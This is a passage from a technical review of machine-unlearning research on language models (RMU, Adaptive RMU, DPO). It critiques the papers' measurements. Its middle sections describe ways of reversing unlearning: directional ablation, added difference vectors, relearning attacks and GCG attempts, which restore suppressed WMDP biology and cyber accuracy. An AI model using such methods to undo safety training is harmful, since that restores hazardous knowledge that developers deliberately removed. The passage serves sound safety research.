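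The same assumption could explain why RMU models resist one kind of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues tried it with two questions on Yi-34B. It worked within 50 steps on the original model, but not within 2,500 on the RMU model. If the hidden state stays near cu whatever the tokens are, the gradient with respect to the tokens is close to zero and gives the search little guidance on which tokens to choose. The search would then fail even if the later layers still held the knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence that RMU removed it.

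### Why alignment rises with the coefficient

Dang and colleagues also measured the cosine between u and the hidden states on forget texts at layer 7, averaged over each text's tokens. The cosines rose with c, and with c = 5 and c = 10 most of them were close to 1. Two random vectors drawn the way RMU draws u have a cosine of about 0.75, so the hidden states had moved towards the target. They can still differ between inputs, because a hidden state with a cosine of 0.99 has a part perpendicular to u that is about 14% as long as the part along it.

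Their explanation uses a formula for the best c. They look for the value that minimises the difference between what later layers compute from cu + ε and what they compute from the original average state on forget data, ĥ. Replacing the later layers by a Jacobian J gives

c = ‖J(ĥ − ε)‖ / ‖Ju‖ · cos( Ju, J(ĥ − ε) )

They conclude from this that a larger c goes with closer alignment. But ĥ comes from the original model and u is fixed before training, so for a given ε the right side of the formula is a constant. The formula therefore gives one optimal c and does not describe how trained hidden states change when a researcher chooses a larger c. The objective is also an odd description of unlearning, because the best c is the one that least changes the later layers' output on forget data.

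If J leaves vectors unchanged and ε is zero, the formula reduces to c = ĥ · u, the original state's projection on u. For ĥ = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), this gives c = 3 and a target of (3, 0), the closest point to ĥ on the line along u. Training with c = 10 would move hidden states towards (10, 0), but the formula does not determine how far they get.

The measured relationship has a simpler explanation. Suppose the original state has length 4 and is perpendicular to u, and training covers half the distance to cu. The new state then has a component of 2 from the original state and c/2 along u:

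| c | Component along u | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.93 |

The cosine rises with c even though training is equally incomplete in every row. It can therefore rise even if a larger c doesn't make hidden states on different inputs more alike.

A larger c also lowered WMDP accuracy further and faster, at the cost of a significant drop on MMLU.

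### Noise sensitivity

To find out how large c should be at each layer, Dang and colleagues measured how strongly layers react to noise. With ξ for a fixed noise vector added to the average hidden state, they define noise sensitivity as

‖g(ĥ + ξ) − g(ĥ)‖² / ‖g(ĥ)‖²

In the original versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it decreased with depth. Dang and colleagues conclude that early layers need a small c and later layers a larger one.

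The practical conclusion is sound, but the measurement does not show that later layers are inherently more robust. Hidden states usually have larger norms at later layers, so the same ξ is a smaller relative change there. Scaling ξ to the hidden state's norm at each layer would test whether later layers are still more robust when the relative change is the same.

In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, noise sensitivity was lowest at layer 8, directly after the layer where RMU had trained the hidden states. Dang and colleagues interpret unlearning as minimising this sensitivity. The low sensitivity could also arise because the hidden states are longer after unlearning.

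### The failure at later layers

Dang and colleagues then applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31, with c fixed at 6.5. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, hidden states on forget texts started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and stayed as they were.

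The loss has so little effect there because the hidden states are much longer than the target vector, 6.5u. Suppose a hidden state is perpendicular to u and has length 2. Its squared distance from 6.5u is 4 + 42.25 = 46.25, and adding 6.5u to the state reduces this to 4, a drop of 91%. For a perpendicular state of length 50, the same addition reduces the squared distance from 2,542.25 to 2,500, a drop of less than 2%. The cosine between this new state and the old one is 0.99, so later layers receive almost the same input as before.

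To reduce the rest of the loss, the trained MLPs would have to shrink the hidden state by adding the negative of what earlier layers added. This negative differs from input to input, so it is much harder to learn than one fixed vector. The retain term also penalises any part of the change that affects ordinary text.

The failure at layers 11 to 31 therefore comes from using this loss with this coefficient. It does not show that the knowledge lies in the first ten layers, or that a vector added at a later layer could not block it.

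### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target proportional to the length of the original hidden state. The forget loss becomes

mean of ‖h − β‖h₀‖u‖²

where β is a constant. They tried values from 2 to 10 and report results for β = 5. Every target still points along u, but its length now varies between inputs. A researcher who wants to try several layers no longer has to search for a new c at each one, although β still needs tuning.

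The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B in percent, with both methods applied at layer 7:

| | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

At this layer, Adaptive RMU lowers the WMDP scores more than RMU does, but it also lowers the MMLU score by 1.8 points more. Increasing c in ordinary RMU has the same two effects, so this comparison doesn't show that adapting the target's length is an improvement. The benefit is clearer at layers 11 to 31, where Adaptive RMU lowers average accuracy by 15.6% on WMDP-Biology and 9.6% on WMDP-Cyber compared with RMU.

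Results for other models vary greatly between neighboring layers. These are WMDP-Biology scores after Adaptive RMU:

| Model | Original | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 | 26.1 | 63.3 | 27.1 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 29.3 | 33.7 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 33.7 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

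In Yi-6B, unlearning worked at layers 7 and 9 but had almost no effect at layer 8. This exception probably reflects how training went at layer 8, since knowledge is unlikely to leave the residual stream for one layer and then return. The failure at layer 31 also seems to reflect training rather than where knowledge is stored. Almost nothing follows this layer, so if the hidden states had reached a target five times their original length, the model would have given nearly the same output to every question. Its score instead equalled the original model's, which suggests that training did not move the states on these questions.

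### Retain data from the same subject

The two terms of the loss conflict severely when the retain set resembles the forget set. Dang and colleagues repeated Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B with harmless biology and computer security texts in place of Wikitext. At most layers, the WMDP-Biology score stayed between 62% and 65%. It fell to 28% at layer 6 and 30% at layer 10, but MMLU also fell to about 30% at those layers, so the method had damaged the whole model. By their measure, the biology forget and retain sets shared 20.8% of their single words and 5.5% of their word pairs. The computer security sets shared 27.5% and 12.3%.

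Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tried to reduce this conflict by changing mainly those entries of the hidden state that are more active on forget texts. They average the activations at the chosen layer over each set and compute an importance for every entry:

importance = log( 1 + forget average / retain average )

The method divides each entry by the largest importance, then multiplies it by a random sign, +1 or −1, and by a coefficient. The resulting vector replaces cu as the target.

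With Wikitext as the retain set, this made little difference. Their method scored 27.2% on WMDP and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU. The results with retain texts from the same subjects were more favorable:

| | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Feature-selective target | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

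The gain is substantial for biology but small for computer security, and all three methods lose at least six points on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method, using Wikitext as the retain set. Without the importance weights, MMLU fell to 51.7%. When they kept the weights but drew random entries between 0 and 1 instead of using random signs, MMLU was 56.7%, 0.4 points below the full method, so the random signs contribute little. Giving every entry the same sign lowered MMLU much further, to 28.8% for +1 and 24.8% for −1. This is surprising because, before weighting, a vector with random entries between 0 and 1 points in a similar direction to the vector whose entries are all +1. Either the vector's direction matters more than Li and colleagues thought, or the training is unstable at some settings.

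### Chosen targets and their side effects

Since RMU also works with other vectors, a researcher can choose one that stands for a concept. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate two sets of prompts, such as true and false answers, and used the probe's direction v in the target h₀ + cv. The table compares these chosen directions with random ones. All the numbers are percentages, and the last column gives the WMDP score before and after unlearning with the chosen direction:

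| Model and direction | Side effect measured | Original | Random v | Chosen v | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 → 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | Negative reviews called positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 54.4 → 26.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 58.7 → 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B, naming capitals | Capitals named without instructions | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 55.7 → 26.6 |

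None of these tests concerns biological weapons or hacking, so the side effects should not appear if the model added v only on forget data. The shift must therefore affect many inputs outside the forget set, even though MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5% in the model that refused every harmless request. Wikitext contains no chat requests, so the retain term may do little to preserve the model's behavior on them.

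The random vectors, which serve as a control, usually had small side effects, but in one run a random vector made Mistral-7B give an invalid answer to 93% of positive film reviews. An instruction vector for putting verbs into the past tense lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on capitals from 24.6% to 2.1%, while a random vector lowered it to 11.2%. These results contradict Dang and colleagues' own report that the instruction vectors left unrelated tasks unaffected.

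They also trained hidden states towards their original values with the component along v removed. Doing this with the refusal direction reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. It also lowered the WMDP score to 38.4% and the MMLU score by almost nine points. Removing a random direction left the WMDP score at 57.5%, presumably because hidden states have only a small component along it.

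Adding the concept vectors at inference, without training, changed truthfulness as intended, but the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector accounts for the side effect, but only training made the loss of knowledge selective.

The target h₀ + cv contains the whole original hidden state, which anyone who knows cv can recover by subtraction. With a random v, Zephyr-7B still scored only 25.6% on WMDP, so a model can score at the level of guessing even when its training target preserves everything in the original state. The later layers may fail because the added vector dominates their normalised input. In the run with a fixed random vector, the new and original hidden states had a cosine of 0.11. If the added vector was perpendicular to the original state and training reached the target, the vector was about nine times as long as the original state. Dang and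 colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge rather than remove it.

### Forget words in harmless questions

A model that reacts to keywords may also react to them in harmless questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget texts. Accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original Zephyr-7B's after RMU and 30.2% lower after Adaptive RMU. After six methods that train on outputs, including versions of NPO and DPO, it was 27.8% to 58.4% lower.

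If accuracy fell from 58% to the level of guessing, that would be a 57% reduction, so RMU's loss is about a third of the maximum. One keyword evidently does not disable the model on every question, so the comparison with a step function is too simple. Accuracy on the altered questions also tended to fall as c increased.

Dang and colleagues compare this effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. Their remedy adds fresh random noise δ to the original model's hidden states on retain data, so the retain term pulls h towards h₀ + δ instead of h₀. This recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7% for Adaptive RMU, while the ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

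Their theory for this remedy is weaker than the results. It assumes that a forget word shifts the hidden state by small random noise centred on zero, whereas RMU trains the model to make a large shift in one direction. Under the formula in their theorem, the probability that the remedy cancels the word's effect is also always below one half.

It is also unclear why the noise helps. If each entry of δ has variance ν and d is the number of entries, the average retain loss at the chosen layer is

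average of ‖h − (h₀ + δ)‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + dν

The last term does not depend on the model's weights, so the noise leaves the average gradient of RMU's retain loss unchanged. Any benefit for RMU must come from the random variation in individual updates. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so noisy gradients lead to smaller effective steps. Part of the improvement could therefore come from these smaller steps. A run with a lower learning rate and no noise would test this.

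## How much of RMU one direction accounts for

If RMU only taught a model to add a fixed vector on forget data, removing that vector would restore the original hidden states and answers. Directional ablation tests this, and any loss that remains afterward needs another explanation.

Suppose the hidden states for two questions are (0, 4, 3) and (0, 4, −3), and later layers use the third number to choose the answer. RMU could turn them into (6, 4, 3) and (6, 4, −3), or into (6, 4, 0) for both. In the first case, ablating the first number restores both original states. In the second, it gives (0, 4, 0) for both questions, so later layers can't tell them apart. This state is the average of the two originals, so the model might still write fluent text about the right subject but get the facts wrong. Shkabrii and colleagues showed that RMU's loss rewards both kinds of change.

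Ablation also removes any component the original state had along the direction. This matters little if the component was small. If the original state had a cosine of 0.1 with the direction, the ablated state still has a cosine of 0.995 with the original.

### Removing the vector from Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test in 2024 and described it in a short research note. They compared the last-token hidden states of Zephyr-7B and its published RMU version on a handful of hazardous prompts. At the input to layer 8, where RMU had trained the hidden states, the cosine similarity between the two models' states fell sharply and the RMU model's states became much longer.

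To estimate the added vector, they took the difference in means between the two models, separately for biology and computer security. They then ablated both directions together at every layer. The RMU model had answered hazardous questions with blank lines and disconnected words, but after the ablation it wrote coherent sentences, and its hidden states were closer to the original model's. Some answers were still wrong. For example, the ablated model said there was no known answer to a biology question that the original model had answered correctly. The ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP-Biology and about 45% of that lost on WMDP-Cyber.

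*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that ablating a separate direction at each layer raised the WMDP-Biology score to 64.7%. The score was 54.2% with Arditi and Chughtai's method and 64.4% for the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested fixed corrections at a single layer of the same RMU model. The table gives accuracy in percent, on 891 questions in the case of biology:

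| Correction | WMDP-Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 55.5 |
| Ablating the RMU model's own biology direction | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| Adding twice the average difference between the original and RMU models | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| Adding a random vector of the same length | 31.2 | 55.5 |

The "own biology direction" is the RMU model's average hidden state on WMDP-Biology minus its average on MMLU. A researcher can compute it without the original model and use it to recover about half of the lost accuracy.

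### Damage to the trained layers

Arditi and Chughtai suggested an explanation for the part that their ablation did not recover. RMU's code changes only the output weights of the MLPs it trains. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If RMU shifts the output vectors of neurons that are active on hazardous texts towards the added vector, the model loses what these neurons contributed before. Ablation removes the added vector but can't restore those contributions. Their preliminary experiments to test this hypothesis were inconclusive.

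The loss gives some support to the idea. For a neuron in the target layer with activation a and output vector w, the gradient of ‖h − cu‖² with respect to w is

2a(h − cu)

A gradient step on this term therefore moves w by a positive multiple of a(cu − h). Ablation can undo the part along cu. The part along −h subtracts some of the hidden state's own content, which ablation can't restore. In Zephyr-7B, hidden states at this layer start shorter than cu, so the −h part is smaller at first. These sizes don't measure how much knowledge is lost, partly because the retain term counteracts both parts.

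Sharma and Trivedi put original layers back into the RMU model, one at a time. The RMU model scored 30.3% on the full set of WMDP-Biology questions and the original model 65.0%. Restoring only the first of the three trained layers raised the score to 63%, only the second to 62%, and only the third to 47%. Inserting any one of the altered layers into the original model left its score at 64–66%.

These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. When only the first layer is restored, the other two still have their altered output weights, yet 94% of the lost accuracy returns. Losing those two layers' original contributions therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on its own. The three layers might still hold copies of the same information, so that the model would lose it only when all three are altered. Or the first altered layer might write a signal that makes the next two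 write the large vector, in which case restoring an early layer would interrupt the process. This could also explain why a separate direction for each layer works better than a single one, since the signal may point in a different direction from the final vector.

### The same test on Gemma-2-2B

The evidence for a second model, Gemma-2-2B, comes from an undergraduate thesis that duahaulaplanh (2026) describes in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*. The thesis uses a linear probe to choose a direction. The probe predicts whether the model's answer will be "junk", meaning incoherent or evasive. Another language model labelled 2,000 answers and marked about 80% of them as junk, because a model this small fails on many questions even without RMU. The probe's score therefore reflects poor answers in general as well as the effect of RMU.

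The candidate directions were differences in means between the RMU model and the original, for each layer and each of the last five token positions. A good candidate had to lower the junk score when ablated from the RMU model and raise it when added to the original model. Ablating it from the original model also had to leave the output nearly unchanged. For both subjects, the best direction came from layer 9. The average of the two served as a shared direction. These are the accuracies in percent:

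| Model | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| RMU, shared direction ablated | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| RMU, biology direction ablated | 50.4 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| RMU, computer security direction ablated | 48.4 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| RMU, random direction ablated | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

The thesis summarises such results by a recovery rate:

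recovery rate = (accuracy after ablation − RMU accuracy) / (original accuracy − RMU accuracy)

The paper reports that ablating the shared direction recovers 74.2% of the lost accuracy for biology and 65.8% for computer security. The accuracies in the table give about 75% and 66%. The rate for computer security is much less certain because RMU lowered that score by only about 8 points, so one point of accuracy changes the rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for biology. RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 6 points, and ablating the shared direction restored 4 of them, so the added vector must affect some general questions too.

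The random direction was perpendicular to the shared one, and ablating it had almost no effect. This control is easy to pass because ablating a random direction barely changes the hidden states, whereas ablating the shared direction removes a large component. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a stricter control for linear probes, with random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the tested direction. A comparable control for RMU would test whether removing any other large component also helps.

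The thesis also examines what leads the model to produce the vector. duahaulaplanh computed which changes to the layer-5 hidden state would most increase the later projection on the shared direction. These changes were then compared with the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. The closest matches concerned subjects such as statistics and C++ memory management in the original model, and included infectious diseases and medical imaging in the RMU model.

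The thesis concludes that RMU builds the direction from the model's knowledge of the forbidden topic, but the measurement is more direct evidence of what triggers the vector. In a weight change of the form u bᵀ, b sets the size of the shift and u sets its direction, so features related to disease can make up b while u remains random.

After the ablation, some biology features still appeared among the matches. Removing one of them, a feature for medical conditions, raised the WMDP-Biology score by 1.1 points and the WMDP-Cyber score by 1.6, so the effect of removing it does not look specific to biology.

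### Similar directions for two subjects

The biology and computer security directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. duahaulaplanh infers that RMU uses one shared mechanism for both subjects. But RMU's random vectors have only positive entries, so two drawn independently have a cosine of about 0.75. If the training used a separate random vector for each subject, a cosine slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

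The good results with the shared direction have the same problem. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.94 with each. Ablating this average leaves only 35% of either vector's length, so it would remove most of both shifts even if they were unrelated.

Testing each subject's direction on the other is more informative. The computer security direction recovered 68.5% of the loss on biology, almost as much as the biology direction's 73.4%. The biology direction recovered only 33.6% of the loss on computer security, compared with 84.8% for the computer security direction. If both subjects shared one vector, either direction should work about equally well for both. Two separate vectors with a cosine of 0.75 would lead to partial recovery, because ablating one leaves 66% of the other's length.

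A better test would remove each direction's component along the all-ones vector before computing the cosine. Two independent RMU vectors would then have a cosine near zero, while a shared mechanism should still produce a high one.

### What the remainder means

The thesis divides the total loss of accuracy, which is 33.2 points for biology, into two parts. Ablating the direction recovers 25.0 points, which the thesis calls the indirect effect of unlearning because it acts through the direction. It calls the other 8.2 points the direct effect of the weight changes and describes them as "deep" unlearning.

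The two parts add up to the total by definition, because the second is what remains after subtracting the first. Treating them as separate causes requires the further assumption that they do not interact. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) explains that, in the standard linear model of such effects, the total equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect if the two causes do not interact. If they do interact, the split leaves out two more components, which the medical *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* describes.

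The vector and the other weight changes probably interact, because accuracy can hardly fall below the level of guessing. Suppose that adding the vector to the original Gemma model lowered its biology score from 58.8% to 25.6%. The vector alone would then cause the entire loss, and the other weight changes would matter only after the vector was removed. The vector's share of the loss would be 75% if measured by removing it from the RMU model, but 100% if measured by adding it to the original. The thesis added the vector to the original model, but it reports the junk score for that test, not the WMDP accuracy.

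Ablation can also lower accuracy by itself. If it lowers the original model's accuracy by 3 points, it may lower the RMU model's by as much, and recovery would then fall short of 100% even if RMU had changed nothing else. Comparing the ablated RMU model with the ablated original would correct for this. The thesis reports that ablation changed the original Gemma model's output probabilities by a divergence of 0.08, where 0 means no change, but it doesn't report the change in accuracy.

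The remainder does not measure how much knowledge was removed. Jiang gives the example of a hidden state (y, y), which holds the same information twice. Ablating the first coordinate gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from it. In Jiang's experiments on small models trained for tasks such as counting brackets, probes fitted after such an ablation were as accurate as the original ones. Whatever suppresses an answer can also occupy several directions, and removing one then leaves the others in place. A researcher could check for this by estimating the difference in means again after the ablation and removing the new direction as well.

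Recovered accuracy gives a lower bound on what the model still knows. A fixed correction is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to a particular one. It could make the model favor one answer letter, but this would not raise the score far above 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. The rest of the recovered accuracy must come from knowledge in the unlearned model. By contrast, putting an original layer back may add knowledge that the unlearned model lacked.

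For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the bound ranges from 48.9% to 64.7% depending on the correction. Linear probe results also depend on the method. Sharma and Trivedi's probes predicted the correct letter from hidden states with 33% accuracy for the RMU model and 67% for the original. When they trained a probe to judge each option separately, accuracy was 48% for the RMU model and 63% for the original. A low score from one method therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

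### Training without an easily reversed shift

One way to prevent such a recovery would be to penalise the shift during training. duahaulaplanh proposes searching for the direction that makes the model's output most uncertain when added, then penalising the squared projection of forget states on it. The proposal is untested and may only shorten the shift. If the search finds RMU's own vector u, training has to minimise

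(x − c)² + λx²

where x is the projection on u and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at x = c/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the model would still write half of the vector.

Another approach, Shkabrii and colleagues' PINT, trains without a fixed target. It penalises the statistical dependence between final-layer hidden states and the tokens that follow them. With the Gaussian kernel, the measure of dependence uses only the distances between hidden states, so adding the same vector to all of them at the final layer does not reduce the loss. Adding a vector at an earlier layer could still reduce the loss if it disrupted everything computed afterwards.

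Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose minor-component unlearning. They start from a principal component analysis of a model's internal activations on forget data. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the remaining minor components each account for little. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and that relearning, which means further training on part of the forget data, reversed these changes most easily. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses as

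1 − exp(−κσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, T the number of training steps and κ a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their version of RMU first removes from h its components along the average hidden state and the leading principal components. It then trains what remains, P(h), with the loss

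mean of ‖P(h) − cu‖²

They also applied the projection to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values and so has no fixed target. In addition, they combined both methods with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The WMDP columns show accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning, and each MMLU column belongs to the WMDP column before it:

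| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | WMDP-Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 | 49.3 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 64.1 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7 → 43.3 | 64.7 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
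| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |

The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber, 64.0% on WMDP-Biology and 65.1% on MMLU. MLP Breaking alone was no more robust than RMU, so removing the fixed target is not enough to make unlearning robust. Adding the projection to plain RMU also made little difference, probably because a random vector already lies mostly outside the dominant components. On average, only 0.8% of its squared length falls within 32 given directions out of 4,096, though the positive entries in RMU's vector could give it a larger component along the average state.

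The projection helped more in combination with CIR. When Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components from MLP Breaking with CIR, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber after relearning was 31.6%. To test whether the choice of components mattered, they instead removed the same number of middle components or random directions, and accuracy was about 37%. The projection's advantage over other techniques is less consistent. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss, did better than the projection on computer security (28.5%) but worse on biology (31.4%).

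These differences are based on few questions. The filtered datasets contain 203 questions on computer security and 144 on biology. Xiao and colleagues measured relearning on the held-out fifth of each, about 41 and 29 questions, so one biology question can change the score by up to 3.4 points.

In a stronger attack, they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on part of the forget data. MLP Breaking with CIR then scored 35.8% on the held-out computer security questions, or 28.7% with the projection. They did not test directional ablation. Their version of RMU still trains hidden states towards one fixed vector, so subtracting a difference in means could undo much of the unlearning, as it does for ordinary RMU.

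## The shift left by unlearning that trains on outputs

DPO, NPO and gradient ascent have no target vector, unlike RMU. Any common shift they cause in the hidden states is a side effect that researchers have to find by comparing the model before and after unlearning.

### How output training can produce a common shift

Let h be the normalised final hidden state just before the answer, w₊ the output-matrix column for the first word of the preferred answer and w₋ the column for the first word of the forbidden one. The difference between their log-probabilities is

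log p₊ − log p₋ = (w₊ − w₋) · h

DPO increases this difference, so it pushes h along w₊ − w₋. Suppose the column for "I", the start of "I don't know", is (4, 0, 0), and the columns for the forbidden answers "Paris" and "Rome" are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The push is then (4, −4, 0) for one question and (4, 0, −4) for the other. Their average is (4, −2, −2), so the common share is 24/32, or 0.75. With many questions, the share approaches one half, because they all push h towards "I" but each pushes it away from a different answer.

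Gradient ascent pushes h along m − w₋, where m is the average of all columns, weighted by the model's current probabilities. NPO pushes in the same direction with varying strength. Neither method uses a preferred answer, so the push is similar across examples only if the forbidden answers begin alike or the model's alternatives to them are similar. A single vector should therefore describe the effect of DPO better than the effect of either gradient ascent or NPO.

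This calculation covers one position at the last layer. Training can produce the same shift by changing weights anywhere earlier in the model, so only measurements can show where the shift begins.

### TOFU in five languages

The most detailed measurements come from Xiang and colleagues, who translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the questions, then made the models unlearn the 40 questions about two of TOFU's fictional authors. Their main method was DPO, with the preferred answer drawn from 100 ways of saying "I don't know". For every forget example, they also trained on ten retain examples, with a loss that penalised any departure from the fine-tuned model's output.

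The researchers scored each answer with a classifier that judges whether it and the true answer imply each other. The classifier agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on average. Word overlap agreed with the annotators only 62% to 68% of the time in the three languages where the researchers compared the two measures. For a Qwen model fine-tuned in English, unlearning in English lowered the English score from 93 to 3 on the forget set and by 7 points on the retain set.

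Unlearning in one language sometimes carried over to another. A Qwen model fine-tuned in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, yet unlearning the two authors in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Unlearning in German lowered it by 29 points, in Chinese by 17 and in Russian by 16.

Xiang and colleagues propose that the languages share a space of concepts, and that unlearning mainly blocks the later step from a concept to words in a particular language. One result supports the shared space. A model fine-tuned in English scored only 11 when asked in German, but telling it to answer in English raised the score by 61 points, so it could retrieve the fact from a German question. The second half of the proposal is harder to reconcile with the Turkish result, because the Turkish answers should have survived if unlearning only blocked the step from concepts to English words.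 The author's name might instead trigger the suppression. Names look much the same in English, German and Turkish, which share an alphabet, and this would explain why unlearning in Chinese or Russian had less effect on the Turkish answers.

### Where the hidden states part

In Qwen2.5-7B, a forget question's last-token hidden states before and after unlearning had a very high cosine similarity through about the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger drop for Chinese. The similarity then fell sharply towards the output. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves fact retrieval largely intact and changes how the later layers turn the facts into an answer.

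The late fall is weak evidence for this conclusion. The final hidden state determines the first word of the answer, so two models that answer differently will differ there whatever the cause. Xiang and colleagues did not train a reference model without the two authors, which might show the same pattern when compared with the fine-tuned model even though it never learned the facts. Activation patching, which moves hidden states between the models, is a more direct way to find out which layers matter.

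The cosine is also insensitive to small shifts. For two vectors a and b of length one,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

A shift of 0.1 leaves the cosine at 0.995, but it completely separates the two models' states if the fine-tuned model's states vary by only about 0.02 along the direction of the shift.

This could explain why a principal component analysis separated the models at an earlier layer than the cosine did. Xiang and colleagues scaled the hidden states of the pretrained, fine-tuned and unlearned models to length one and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. On Chinese questions, the fine-tuned and unlearned models formed separate clusters by layer 10. On English questions, they often stayed in the same broad cluster, although the two models' states for the same question were some distance apart. So, at least for Chinese, unlearning had changed the hidden states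 well before the last third of the layers.

In the same plots, the unlearned model was clearly separate from the pretrained one from the earliest layers. Xiang and colleagues expected successful unlearning to bring the two together, and they took the gap as a sign that the knowledge remains. But the unlearned model had also been fine-tuned on 198 other authors and was supposed to keep what it had learned about them. A reference model would differ from the pretrained model for the same reason, so the gap does not show that any knowledge of the two forgotten authors remains.

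Two distances describe the shift better. The first, between the average normalised states of the fine-tuned and unlearned models, measures the part of the shift common to all questions. The second, the average distance between the two models' states for the same question, also includes what is specific to each question. For most languages, the first distance stayed roughly constant across the layers, while the second was small at first and grew sharply near the output. Chinese was again an exception, with a larger common shift at about layers 8 to 18.

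Unlearning with DPO therefore produces a common shift, which is present long before the cosine falls. Later layers probably kept adding to this shift, because otherwise the growing length of the hidden states would have diluted it and the distance would have fallen.

The common share of the shift must also fall with depth. If the distance between the averages were 0.1 at every layer, and the typical distance for one question rose from 0.12 to 0.5, the share would drop from about 0.69 to 0.04. These numbers are invented, but the measured curves have this shape. A fixed vector therefore describes the small change in the earlier layers fairly well, but describes the large change near the output poorly.

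### Subtracting the suppression direction

To test whether the common shift suppresses answers, Xiang and colleagues needed a direction that contained none of the forgotten facts. They went back to the fine-tuned model and made a copy of it unlearn other authors, taken from the retain set. They ran both models on English questions about these authors, averaged the differences between the normalised hidden states at the last token, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a suppression direction g for each layer. During generation, they then changed the hidden states of the original unlearned model to

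h′ = h − α‖h‖g

at several consecutive layers. The forgotten authors played no part in computing g.

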